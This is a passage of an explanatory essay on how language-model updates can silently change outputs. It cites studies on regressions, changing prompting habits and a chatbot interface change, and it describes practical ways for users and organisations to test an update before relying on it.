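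Larger model changes tend to cause more problems. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When newer models replaced older ones under the same prompt, major overhauls could cause severe losses, while minor updates within a generation were often more stable. One of the study's two prompts also suffered much larger losses than the other for nearly all the model families. This may help explain why some prompts work almost as well after a change of model, as the one tuned for Claude 3 Haiku did, while others fail.

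The same study found that going back to the old version can lose more correct answers than the upgrade did. In the example, upgrading loses 10 of the old version's 80 correct answers (12.5%), while reverting loses 15 of the new version's 85 (17.6%). An operator who has begun to learn the new version may therefore face a second disruption if her team undoes the update.

Behavior that a prompt doesn't ask for seems especially likely to change when a model is updated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3, checking whether their answers met particular requirements. Most updates left performance stable or improved it, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't mention, almost twice the rate for those it did. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that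 was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Users who had come to expect such text would have had no reason to request it.

People may be leaving more unsaid than they used to. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, analysed 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. They suggest that users have updated their idea of what the system can work out. If so, the users are probably right about current models, but they may also be relying more on default behaviour that the next update could change. (The prompts may come from different people in the two years, so the shift doesn't show that individuals changed their habits.)

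People seem to adjust when they know they have a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that the variety of their wording differed significantly between their last sessions with the old model and their first with the new one. But these users had chosen to switch, and someone who doesn't notice an update has no reason to start experimenting.

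Some updates are easy to miss. In September 2026, Mistral changed its chat interface during a study that repeatedly asked chatbots to rate presidential actions and proposed reforms. The main visible sign for users was that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat". With the same prompts, the chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became almost three times as long, according to *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026). Its ratings also became more consistent and closer to those of other models, so the new version may have been better. But anyone who had learned to interpret a 3 from the old chatbot would have misread a 3 from the new one.

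### Checking an update

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that language model providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has got worse. It proposes that organisations build tests for the failures that matter to them and review any update that falls below a set standard. Software can also help people see changes they hadn't thought to test for. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a method that finds word patterns that are more common in one version's output than in another's. After one upgrade, a prompt for a medical story began to produce stories with oatmeal for breakfast. In another case, which users might care about more, the upgrade changed how often characters were women.

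More simply, the drone operator could save instructions that have produced good maps and enter them again after each update. If the update spoils one good result in eight, as in the example with 87.5% compatibility, ten saved instructions have a 74% chance of revealing at least one problem, and twenty have a 93% chance. These figures assume she chose the instructions at random from those that worked. If the update affects only lakes and all her examples are rivers, she won't find the problem. With a noisy system, she would also need to repeat each instruction.

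To test whether an update has made the drone worse at finding people, she needs cases where she already knows the answer. The team could save video from past searches that eventually found the walker, including those where the drone flew over the walker without detecting them, and run the new software on it before the next search.
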